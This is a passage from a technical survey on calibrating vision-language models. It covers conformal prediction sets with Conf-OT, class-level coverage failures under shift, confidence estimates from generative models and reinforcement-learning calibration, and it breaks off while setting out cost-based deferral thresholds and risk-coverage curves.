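With any of these scores, a zero-shot model may return sets that are valid but too large to be useful. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) proposes Conf-OT to shrink them, using optimal transport to adjust the probabilities of the calibration and target images together. Optimal transport finds the best way to distribute a fixed supply over fixed demands. Here, it distributes the labels over the images so that the total similarity is high, each label's share matches its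 frequency in the calibration set, and each image receives the same total. A term that rewards entropy keeps the assignments soft.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. Suppose pasture and crop are equally common, but the model gives four tiles pasture probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The pasture probabilities add up to 3.0 and the crop probabilities to 1.0, when both should add up to 2.0. The method multiplies every pasture value by 2/3 and every crop value by 2, then rescales each tile's values to sum to one. The pasture probabilities become 75%, 57%, 44% and 33%, so crop is now the more likely label for the last two tiles. Conf-OT repeats these steps three times, then runs split conformal prediction on the adjusted probabilities.

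Adapting the model to the calibration labels would make the calibration images look easier than new ones. Conf-OT avoids most of this problem because it treats both groups of images alike and uses the labels only to count class frequencies. The treatment isn't exactly equal, since those frequencies come from the calibration images alone, but the measured coverage stayed on target. The table shows averages over 15 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/16 with a coverage target of 90%.

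| Score | Coverage (%) | Labels per set | Coverage with Conf-OT (%) | Labels per set with Conf-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 89.9 | 5.5 | 90.0 | 4.4 |
| APS | 90.0 | 9.9 | 89.9 | 7.6 |
| RAPS | 90.0 | 8.1 | 90.0 | 6.7 |

The sets shrank by about 20%, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. Much of the gain came from knowing the class frequencies. When the researchers assumed equal frequencies instead, the LAC sets shrank only from 5.5 to 5.3 labels. The method needs no training and added about a second of running time for 50,000 ImageNet images.

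These experiments split each dataset in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. Conf-OT therefore dealt with the difference between CLIP's training data and the task, not one between the calibration and target images. The 15 datasets included sketches, but the calibration images for those were sketches too.

### Classes that the average hides

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested the harder case, in which the calibration images are ordinary photographs and the target images are different. They used CLIP, OpenCLIP (an openly trained counterpart) and SigLIP, with encoders of the same size. They calibrated each model on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, aiming for 90% coverage, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the average coverage with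 APS, in percent.

| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

APS coverage held up fairly well except on ImageNet-A. LAC did much worse, with coverage of 77–84% on the sketches and 29–45% on ImageNet-A. SigLIP needs a softmax before APS makes sense, because its yes-or-no scores don't sum to one. Adding the softmax reduced the average set for a sketch from 940 of the 1,000 labels to 9.3, compared with 26.7 for CLIP.

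Coverage on the sketches averaged 86%, but when Sharma and Dutta computed it separately for each class, 10–12% of the classes were below 70%. In the worst class, none of the sets contained the true label. There are about 50 sketches per class, so some variation is due to chance. To allow for this, they simulated 1,000 classes that all had a true coverage of 90%. At least one class fell below 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations, so chance cannot explain a hundred or more classes below that level.

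They also report that 41–44% of classes had coverage below the 90% target, but this is weaker evidence. With 50 images per class and a true coverage of 90%, chance alone would put about 38% of classes below the target.

Average coverage can stay high because most classes have high coverage. If 12% of the classes had 50% coverage and the rest had 91%, the average would be 86%. The problem also exists without any shift, as the worst class had coverage of about 20% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) likewise found average coverage of 89.8% on ImageNet, with some classes far below the target and others above it.

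Better models didn't remove the failures. The largest SigLIP model tested got 72.8% of the sketches right, yet coverage was still below 70% for 11% of its classes. Six models trained on different collections of web data each had at least one class with zero coverage. Of these, the model with the second-highest accuracy on ordinary ImageNet had the largest share of failing classes, 14.5%.

Some classes also had low coverage on datasets with fewer labels than ImageNet, so ImageNet's long label list was not the only cause. On unshifted photographs of 196 car models, CLIP's coverage averaged 90% but was only 18% for the worst class. On the 101 dishes of Food-101, where all three models were right on more than 86% of pictures, coverage for the worst classes was near 80%, about as low as chance alone would produce. After heavy blurring, 52% of OpenCLIP's food classes had coverage too low for chance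 to explain. Sharma and Dutta did not test satellite or medical images.

### Why source data do not reveal them

Sharma and Dutta found that a class's coverage on the sketches was correlated with the model's accuracy on that class, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The set contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the model's top label was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. CLIP was right on 48% of the sketches, which is consistent with the observed average coverage of 86% (0.48 × 98% + 0.52 × 75%). If the model nearly always gets a class wrong, almost none of that class's sketches have the higher coverage. In the failing classes, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth, often too low to pass a threshold fitted to photographs.

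These classes would have been hard to identify from the source data, because the classes that were difficult as photographs were mostly not the ones that were difficult as sketches. A class's coverage, accuracy, confidence and true-label probability on ordinary ImageNet each had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage on the sketches. Sharma and Dutta don't rule out that a more elaborate combination of source measurements might do better.

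Unlabelled sketches don't solve the problem either. Coverage for greenhouses is measured on the tiles that really show greenhouses, but without labels we know only which tiles the model classifies as greenhouses. Sharma and Dutta set a threshold for each class using the model's own predictions as labels. Average coverage fell to 61–71%, and 36–57% of classes had coverage below 70%. This is probably because the method sets each class's threshold on images the model confidently assigned to that class and ignores the ones it missed.

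The table compares the repairs for CLIP on the sketches.

| Method | Information from the target | Average coverage (%) | Worst class (%) | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86.2 | 0 | 26.7 |
| A threshold per class, from photographs | None | 87.3 | 0 | 45.3 |
| A threshold per group of similar classes | None | 83.0 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8 | 0 | 27.9 |
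| A threshold per class, from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1 | 75 | 39.2 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage almost completely and roughly halved the typical class's shortfall. The worst class stayed at zero, and no setting that Sharma and Dutta tried raised it above 2%. They got the same result with the original code. This may be because Conf-OT, apart from rescaling each image, multiplies a label's values by the same factor on every image. It can make "greenhouse" more likely everywhere, but it can't move the label from warehouses to greenhouses. If the model already predicts greenhouses about as often as they occur, but on the wrong tiles, Conf-OT has nothing to correct.

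Raising the target for average coverage does not solve the problem either. With a target of 99.9%, coverage of the worst class reached 31%, but the sets contained an average of 453 labels.

### What labels for every class buy

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires labelled examples of each class. With five or fewer labelled sketches per class, every set had to contain all 1,000 labels. Coverage for the worst class was 41–46% with ten sketches per class and 50–55% with 15, or 15,000 labelled sketches in total.

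Most of this remaining shortfall comes from small samples. With ten labels in a class, the threshold is the highest of ten scores, and the chance that the class's true coverage is below 50% is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Among 1,000 classes, we should expect about one such failure. Under the Beta distribution, the median coverage of the worst class is 48%, close to what Sharma and Dutta measured.

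The problem is much smaller for the office, which has only ten classes. With ten labels per class, the median coverage of its worst class would be 76%. Another advantage of a threshold per class is that its guarantee still holds when class frequencies change, as long as the distribution of images within each class stays the same.

Rare classes are again the obstacle. If greenhouses make up only 1% of the territory, a random sample will contain too few. The surveyor could search for them, but the ones that are easy to find may also be easy to classify, which would make the threshold too strict. A compromise is to let similar classes share a threshold. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, this often worked better than a single threshold for all classes or a separate one for each when labels were limited. In Sharma and Dutta's tests, however, grouping classes using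 photographs did not help with sketches, so the office should form the groups using its own tiles.

### Few-shot methods for medical models

Hospitals often have around 16 labelled images per disease and would like to use them both to adapt the model and to calibrate the sets. Doing this directly breaks the guarantee, because an adapter fitted to the calibration images gives their true labels unusually high probabilities, which makes the threshold too strict for new patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that even choosing the better of two models on the calibration images invalidates the guarantee.

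Two methods avoid this. *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) introduces SCA-T, which adapts the model on calibration and test images together, without matching any image to its label. SCA-T makes individual predictions more decisive while keeping overall class frequencies close to those in the calibration set. The paper tests it on nine datasets of tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with 16 labels per class on average. At a coverage target of 90%, the LAC sets shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 labels, nearly 18%, and coverage stayed at 90%. TransCLIP, an adaptation method not designed for this purpose, produced even smaller sets, but their coverage was only 73%.

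The second method does use the labels for adaptation. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) give the new image a candidate label, add it to the labelled images, refit the classifier, and check whether the new image's score is among the highest. They repeat this for every label and keep the labels for which the score is not among the highest. When the candidate is the true label, refitting treats the new image exactly like the others, so exchangeability still holds.

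Refitting once per label for each image would normally be slow, so the method replaces training with a formula that adds the embeddings of a class's labelled images to the embedding of its label text. On a skin-tissue dataset with 16 classes, this took 30 milliseconds per image instead of 2.8 seconds. The label sets were up to 27% smaller than with ordinary split conformal prediction, and average coverage stayed at the target.

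Coverage on individual datasets often missed the target, even for split conformal prediction without any adaptation. The researchers point out that the test images came from different patients than the labelled ones, and that the labelled sets contained equal numbers of each class, unlike the test data. Either difference can break the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires. An office that labels ten tiles of each type has the same class balance problem if it uses one threshold for all types.

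Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, studied a change of clinic by calibrating four models on one collection of skin images and testing them on two others, with a coverage target of 95%. For BiomedCLIP, one of these models, a method that gives more weight to similar calibration images had an average coverage of 96.4% on the first test collection, but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a skin change that can develop into cancer.

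CALCoDe uses cross-validation on the source data to find classes with low coverage, then gives those classes more lenient thresholds calculated from separate labels. It also abstains on images that look too different from the source data. This raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. Across the four models, the worst class averaged 97.0% coverage, up from 86.4% with the earlier method.

This seems to contradict Sharma and Dutta, who could not identify failing classes from source data. But CALCoDe's sets contained an average of 6.7 of the seven possible labels, and sets that large leave out few classes, whichever ones the method protects. On the second collection, of ordinary clinical photographs, the sets averaged 4.99 of five labels. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge that such sets have little diagnostic value and conclude that calibration cannot separate diseases that the model's embeddings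 do not distinguish.

### Is average coverage enough?

A defender of conformal prediction can reply that none of this is a failure of the method. The theorem guarantees only average coverage, not coverage for each class, and it requires exchangeability, which calibrating on photographs and testing on sketches violates. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage doesn't imply coverage of subgroups and need not hold under shift.

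This is correct as a defence of the mathematics. The failing classes are also mostly ones that CLIP recognises badly, so some of the failure comes from the model. Sharma and Dutta concede that they can't fully separate the two causes. Still, their results for sketches with their own class thresholds show that the same scores can cover the worst class much better than they do with a single threshold, if the user has the labels and accepts larger sets.

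The reply is less convincing as advice to users, who usually act on one image at a time. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on seven skin conditions, the guarantee held on average, but the sets included the correct label too often for harmless moles and too rarely for melanoma. A doctor who reads "90% coverage" beside a patient's set would probably assume the figure applies to melanoma.

Average coverage doesn't make the sets informative either. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a test with two possible answers. A model can reach 90% coverage by giving the right single answer to 80% of patients, a wrong one to 10% and both answers to the remaining 10%. Another model can reach it by giving both answers to 90% of patients and a wrong single answer to the rest. Both models meet the guarantee, but the second is useless.

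Whether average coverage is enough therefore depends on the purpose. If the office wants a shortlist of labels to speed up the surveyor's work on all tiles, an average of 90% may be enough. If it wants to find every greenhouse, the average is nearly irrelevant, because greenhouses could have zero coverage and lower the average by only one point. The office should then report coverage and set size for greenhouses separately, with the number of labelled greenhouses used to calculate them. Mehrtens and colleagues add that anyone who collects enough labels for every subgroup should consider whether to use them to improve the classifier instead.

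## Obtaining confidence from models that answer in text

Conformal prediction needs a score for every candidate label. CLIP supplies these scores, but a generative VLM may return only text. If the mapping office shows such a model a tile and asks for the type of land cover, the model might reply only "pasture". The office can estimate confidence from a number the model writes, the probabilities of the model's words, or the agreement between repeated answers, but these estimates can differ widely for the same tile.

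### Three sources of confidence

Users can obtain a stated confidence by adding one line to the prompt that requests a number from 0 to 100. The model might reply "pasture, 90%". It generates the "90" the same way it generates "pasture", as a likely continuation of the text, so the number may not depend on how clearly the image shows pasture.

Token probabilities are the numbers from which the model produces its text. A generative model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages these probabilities over the $T$ tokens of the answer, $y_1,\dots,y_T$, given the image and question $x$:

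$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Suppose the model answers "annual crop", with a probability of 60% for "annual" and 98% for "crop" given "annual". The average is 79%, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.60 × 0.98, or 59%. Averaging therefore favours labels with easily guessed endings. Synonyms cause the opposite problem, because "pasture" and "meadow" split the probability of a single class. The office can avoid both problems by listing its ten classes as A to J and reading the probability of the chosen letter. But if the model writes out its reasoning first, the letter may merely repeat the conclusion, and its probability will be close to 100%.

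Agreement between repeated answers gives a confidence estimate from the text alone. The office asks the same question ten times with random sampling, and if seven replies are "pasture", the confidence is 70%. For a one-letter answer, this is a noisy estimate of the token probability, with a standard deviation of up to 16 points for ten replies. The sampling temperature, which divides the logits of the next token, also distorts the estimate. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*. At that setting, if one letter has a 70% probability and another has the remaining 30%, the first comes up about 80% of the time. Agreement is more informative when the model reasons before it answers, because each run can then reason differently.

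Not all of these sources are available when the office reaches a model only through a company's interface.

| Source | What it requires | Available through a company's interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | An extra line in the prompt | Yes, if the model follows the format |
| Agreement | Several answers per image | Yes, at several times the cost |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output tokens | For some models |
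| Internal states | The model's weights | No |

Companies often withhold token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, but Fazla and colleagues obtained them for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. The office should check whether they are available before it chooses a model.

### Stated confidence in poor photographs

Ferdous compared stated confidence with token probability in two openly available models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model identified the dish in 100 photographs from Food-101 by choosing from four options. Each photograph was tested in its original form and with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution at three strengths each, which gave 19 versions per photograph and 1,900 predictions per model.

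Qwen2-VL got 99% of the originals right, and at least 87% in every other condition except severe low light. There, with the brightness cut to 15% and noise added, its accuracy was 22%, no better than guessing, but its mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. In a small pilot with three different prompts, SmolVLM stated its confidence as a number in only one of 15 replies.

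The table shows how well the two sources detected Qwen2-VL's errors in six of the conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Medium low light | 92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 92 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
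| Severe low light | 22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability looks far better in every row except the last, but some of the results depend on a single wrong answer. The originals produced only one, so an AUROC of 0.92 means that this answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous singles out four conditions in which the difference between the two sources is statistically robust, and each of them also contains only one wrong answer. The three conditions with seven or eight errors are better evidence, and in all of them the 95% intervals for the two sources don't overlap.

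In severe low light, token probability also failed. Its mean fell by only 6 points while accuracy fell by 77, and the interval for its AUROC includes 0.5. SmolVLM showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and the AUROC of its token probability was 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before passing the image to the model.

Ferdous also tried temperature scaling on Qwen2-VL's stated confidence. The model was underconfident on undamaged photographs, where its stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%. Fitting therefore gave a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the log-odds and turns 90% into 99%. This cut the ECE on those photographs from 9.0% to 0.2%. In severe low light, the same temperature raised stated confidence from 87% to 98%, and the ECE rose from 65% to 76%. Hekler and colleagues saw the same effect in conventional classifiers that were underconfident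 on clean images.

These results come from one dataset, with 100 images per condition and artificial damage, and from two small models that were already old in 2026. Picking one dish out of four is also much easier than most real tasks. The near-constant 90% confidence may be partly due to the prompt, which contained a worked example with a confidence of 85.

### Larger and compressed models

In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tests whether a larger model does better. Ferdous also tests quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. All three versions of Qwen2-VL in the table fit on a 16 GB graphics card. They received the same 100 photographs with the same types of damage. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions, except in the last row.

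| | 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 2 billion, 4-bit | 7 billion, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.4 | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| Replies with a stated confidence (%) | 99 | 64 | 100 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy in severe low light (%) | 60 | 59 | 80 |

The larger model always stated its confidence as a number, but that number still predicted errors poorly. The model's token probability predicted them very well, with an AUROC of 0.89 even in severe low light. Ferdous concludes that a fixed amount of memory is better used for more parameters than for more bits per parameter.

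Quantization barely affected the small model's accuracy but lowered the AUROC of its token probability from 0.95 to 0.80. Some of this drop may come from the reply format, because the quantized model often wrote only "beignets" instead of "Answer: beignets". The probability of the first token then reflects both how likely the model was to leave out "Answer" and how confident it was about the dish.

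Ferdous also set a cut-off on token probability that accepted 90% of the undamaged photographs, and applied it to the damaged ones. The larger model accepted 39% of the photographs in severe low light and got none of those wrong. The small compressed model accepted 65% of the photographs with severe glare and got 18% of those wrong. The larger model's result is encouraging, but it rests on only 39 answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 9%.

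The follow-up also casts doubt on the most striking number in the earlier study. The same small model at 16 bits, on the same kind of dark photographs, was right 60% of the time in the follow-up and 22% in the earlier study. One known difference is that the follow-up counts a bare "beignets", with no stated confidence, as a right answer. That can't explain the whole gap, because only about 1% of this model's 1,900 replies lacked a stated confidence. Even if all of those were correct answers in severe low light, they would account for fewer than 30 of the 38 points. Accuracy clearly falls in the dark, but how far is uncertain.

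### Proprietary models and medical questions

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They had to rely on the models' stated confidence because token probabilities were not available. They asked 36 easy questions about everyday photographs and 29 hard ones about scenes in Japan, then repeated them after degrading the images with noise, blur and compression at five strengths. All three models were overconfident. On the hard questions, their ECE rose steadily as the images got worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. On the easy questions, ECE rose only slightly with blur and compression.

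These models could also decline to answer, which the multiple-choice format in Ferdous's studies did not allow. GPT-4 Vision declined most often on the hard questions and had the lowest ECE. Its ECE was lower partly because Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE. In another test, of 13 counting tasks, the models had to give ranges that would contain the true number 95% of the time. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it.

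The samples are small and the models date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern has appeared again since. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) added noise to the part of an image that contained the answer and found that accuracy fell sharply while mean confidence hardly changed.

Fazla and colleagues compared token probability with agreement on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, including CT scans and photographs of skin. They tested 12 models and collected ten answers per question. The table shows five of the models, and its token probability is the probability of the chosen letter.

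| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, letter | AUROC, agreement | ECE, letter (%) | ECE, agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 20.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 12.6 | 26.9 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 39.3 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 53.1 | 39.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 33.3 | 45.1 |

The probability of the letter was among the best error detectors for 11 of the 12 models, and it requires the model to answer only once. But it detected errors much less well than it did on Ferdous's food photographs, and it performed worst for the least accurate model. Fazla and colleagues conclude that the quality of any such confidence depends mainly on how accurate the model is on the images being tested. Confidence is therefore unlikely to compensate for a weak model.

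Replacing the correct option with "None of the options is correct" made accuracy fall sharply but hardly changed the confidence. CLIP has the same difficulty when the true label is missing from its list, but a generative model could have chosen the new option. The original confidence was still somewhat useful, because the answers with low confidence before the change were the most likely to fail after it.

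### Training a model to state its confidence

Nobody had trained most of these models to state a calibrated number. A common way to do so is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The method RLCR uses the reward

$$R=r-(c-r)^2$$

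The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90% gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% gets −0.04. On average, the penalty is smallest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, object that a single number mixes two kinds of error. A model may misread the image, or it may read the image correctly and reason badly. Their model therefore describes the image, reasons about it, and states one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning. The confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two:

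$$c=\frac{2\,c_{\text{see}}\,c_{\text{reason}}}{c_{\text{see}}+c_{\text{reason}}}$$

With 30% for seeing and 90% for reasoning, this gives 45%, where an ordinary average would give 60%.

Training the confidence in seeing requires a target, and there are no labels for which descriptions are right. Xiao and colleagues construct one from two measurements. They cover 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the description change ($D$). If these hardly change, the words probably came from habits of language and not from the image. They also measure the average entropy of the tokens ($H$), which is low when the model is sure of its wording. The target is a rescaled version of

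$$S=\log D-\log H$$

A description can depend strongly on the image and still be wrong. For example, a model could mistake plastic greenhouses for warehouse roofs with low entropy, and only when the greenhouses are visible, which would produce a high $S$. On 1,500 descriptions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had graded, the score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested it on 13 benchmarks. The table gives the averages.

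| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 0.524 | 42.1 |
| One confidence (RLCR) | 70.4 | 0.694 | 16.7 |
| Two confidences, no target for seeing | 70.1 | 0.682 | 16.4 |
| Two confidences, with the target | 71.5 | 0.751 | 12.1 |
| The same, with larger penalties for uncertain descriptions | 72.7 | 0.763 | 9.8 |

RLCR, the best of the rival methods, accounts for most of the reduction in ECE. Splitting the confidence in two had no effect until the model also had a target for visual perception. Higher accuracy also explains much of the improvement. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout and its confidence had stayed the same, the 21-point gain in accuracy alone would have halved the ECE.

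When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of mathematical problems, the trained model lost much more confidence than the untrained one. Its mean confidence fell from 83% to 22%, while the untrained model's fell from 93% to 70%. The method was less successful on MMMU-Pro, a hard benchmark that covers many subjects, where the ECE was still 33.5%. None of the 13 benchmarks focuses on satellite images or damaged photographs. The office could not repeat the training with a few dozen labels, but it could use a model that someone else had trained this way.

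### Does the number depend on the reasoning?

A model's stated confidence may depend little on the reasoning it writes out first. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* by changing or hiding parts of a model's text before it stated its confidence. When they swapped the description of the image for a different one, the confidence of the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B stayed almost the same in about 40% of cases, compared with 82–90% for the version that Xiao and colleagues had trained. When they hid the entire text, the untrained model's confidence fell by 4 points on average, and the trained model's rose by 1.

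Planting a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer lowered confidence by only 5 or 6 points in either version. The trained model wrote at least one phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its texts, but its confidence did not systematically fall after these phrases.

Yet on the ten benchmarks in this study, the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.54 for the untrained model. Confidence that does not depend on the reasoning can still be informative, because the model still receives the image and the question when the reasoning text is hidden. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. That works as long as new questions resemble the training problems. On the office's map, the question is the same for every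 tile, so the model would have to recognise a difficult tile from the image alone.

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that a stated confidence is testimony, not a measurement, so it should respond to reasons and contrary evidence, as a good witness does. By that standard, a low ECE is not enough. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, add that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same, so confidence is a separate signal that needs its own tests.

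### Reading confidence from inside a medical model

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, estimate confidence from a medical VLM's internal states instead of having the model state it. They train the VLM only to answer correctly and then freeze it, so its answers do not change. Small additional networks, together called DualRead, learn to predict whether each answer is right. Their inputs are the VLM's state just before it begins to answer, its state when the answer is complete, and its representations of the parts of the image that are most similar to its representation of the answer.

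The separation is well motivated because training for accuracy alone can ruin stated confidence. On six medical datasets not used in the training, such training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B from 45% to 49% but lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.70 to 0.51.

Xie and colleagues fitted DualRead on labelled questions from SLAKE, a medical dataset. The table compares the AUROC of DualRead with the AUROC of agreement between eight answers, on new SLAKE questions and on VQA-RAD, one of the six other datasets.

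| Model | Source | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | DualRead | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Agreement | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | DualRead | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Agreement | 0.74 | 0.74 |

DualRead did very well on the dataset it was fitted to but scored about 20 points lower on the other. Its average AUROC across all six new datasets was 0.67 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.65 for MedGemma, and SAPLMA, a simpler method that also reads internal states, did slightly better. The performance of agreement varied much less between datasets, probably because it has no fitted parameters. A hospital with plenty of labels from its own scanners and access to the model's weights has good reason to try DualRead. Agreement is the safer choice for a hospital with few labels, although it requires generating eight answers per question.

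Xie and colleagues also tested whether the confidence depends on the image. They replaced each image with another real image for which the same question has a different answer, then examined cases where the model repeated its old answer and was now wrong. On SLAKE, DualRead's confidence was lower for the new image in roughly three quarters of these cases, while stated confidence did no better than chance.

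### The strongest models of 2026

The most recent evidence on leading proprietary models comes from text-only questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, and measured the average Brier score of their stated confidence (lower is better). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

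A strong model's stated confidence can be informative, at least for text. The Brier score doesn't isolate calibration, however, because it also depends on accuracy. A model that is well calibrated on arithmetic and word puzzles may still state 90% confidence in an answer about an image it cannot make out.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* found that many VLMs are badly calibrated, but that models which use images as part of their reasoning are consistently better calibrated. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models cope better with unclear or anomalous images, but still tend to follow the instruction to answer, and so give confident answers where none is justified.

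No published study seems to have compared stated confidence, token probability and agreement in the strongest multimodal models of late 2026 on damaged or unfamiliar images. Ferdous compared models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, but two sizes of one older model family are too little to extrapolate from.

An office that wants to use such a model has to run the test itself. It can send each of its 50 randomly chosen, labelled tiles to the model ten times, asking for a letter and a confidence each time, for 500 requests in total. It should record the exact version of the model, since the company may replace it. Fifty tiles are enough to reveal gross overconfidence. But if the model is right on 96% of them, the sample contains only two errors, which are too few to compare how well different sources of confidence identify errors using AUROC. This comparison needs more labels when the model is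 more accurate.

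## Deciding when to act on a prediction and when to defer

For each tile, the mapping office can put the model's label on the map or defer by sending the tile to the surveyor. The cheaper choice depends on the chance that the label is right and on what errors and reviews cost.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a wrong label costs the office 20 and a review costs 1. If the label is right with probability $p$, acting on it costs $20(1-p)$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than reviewing when

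$$20(1-p)<1,\quad\text{or}\quad p>1-\tfrac{1}{20}=95\%$$

In general, the confidence threshold for acting on a prediction is one minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the optimal rule of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The rule assumes that a label's confidence is the probability that it is right. If labels with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 75% of the time, accepting one costs $20\times 0.25=5$ on average instead of 1. Underconfidence wastes money too. If labels with a stated confidence of 90% are right 99% of the time, the office pays 1 for a review that saves only 0.2 on average. Miscalibration is harmless when it doesn't change the decision. A tile with 60% confidence that should have 40% goes to the surveyor either way, although the 20-point gap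 still counts towards the ECE.

We have assumed so far that the surveyor makes no mistakes. If the surveyor mislabels 5% of the deferred tiles, the expected cost of a review rises to $1+20\times 0.05=2$, and the threshold falls to 90%.

Some errors may also be worse than others. Suppose missing a greenhouse has a loss of 100 and confusing pasture with crop has a loss of 5. If the model gives a tile 97% for pasture, 2% for greenhouse and 1% for crop, labelling it pasture has an expected loss of 2.05. The surveyor should check the tile despite the 97% if checking has a lower expected loss. This calculation requires a well-calibrated probability for greenhouses, which top-label ECE doesn't measure.

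In breast screening, the decision to defer depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the work of reviewing examinations. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied a commercial image classifier to Norwegian records from 2004 to 2021. Dismissing the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found at screening. Dismissal without review is therefore justified only if saving about 6,650 reviews outweighs the harm of missing one such cancer. The same group contained 625 cancers that were found between screenings, but human readers hadn't caught those at screening either. About 99.9% of the dismissals would have been correct, but calling every examination negative would have been correct about 99.2% of the time.

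### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what each possible threshold would achieve. Out of $n$ predictions, let $A_\tau$ be the group whose confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$, and $|A_\tau|$ its size. The accepted share and the error rate among accepted cases are

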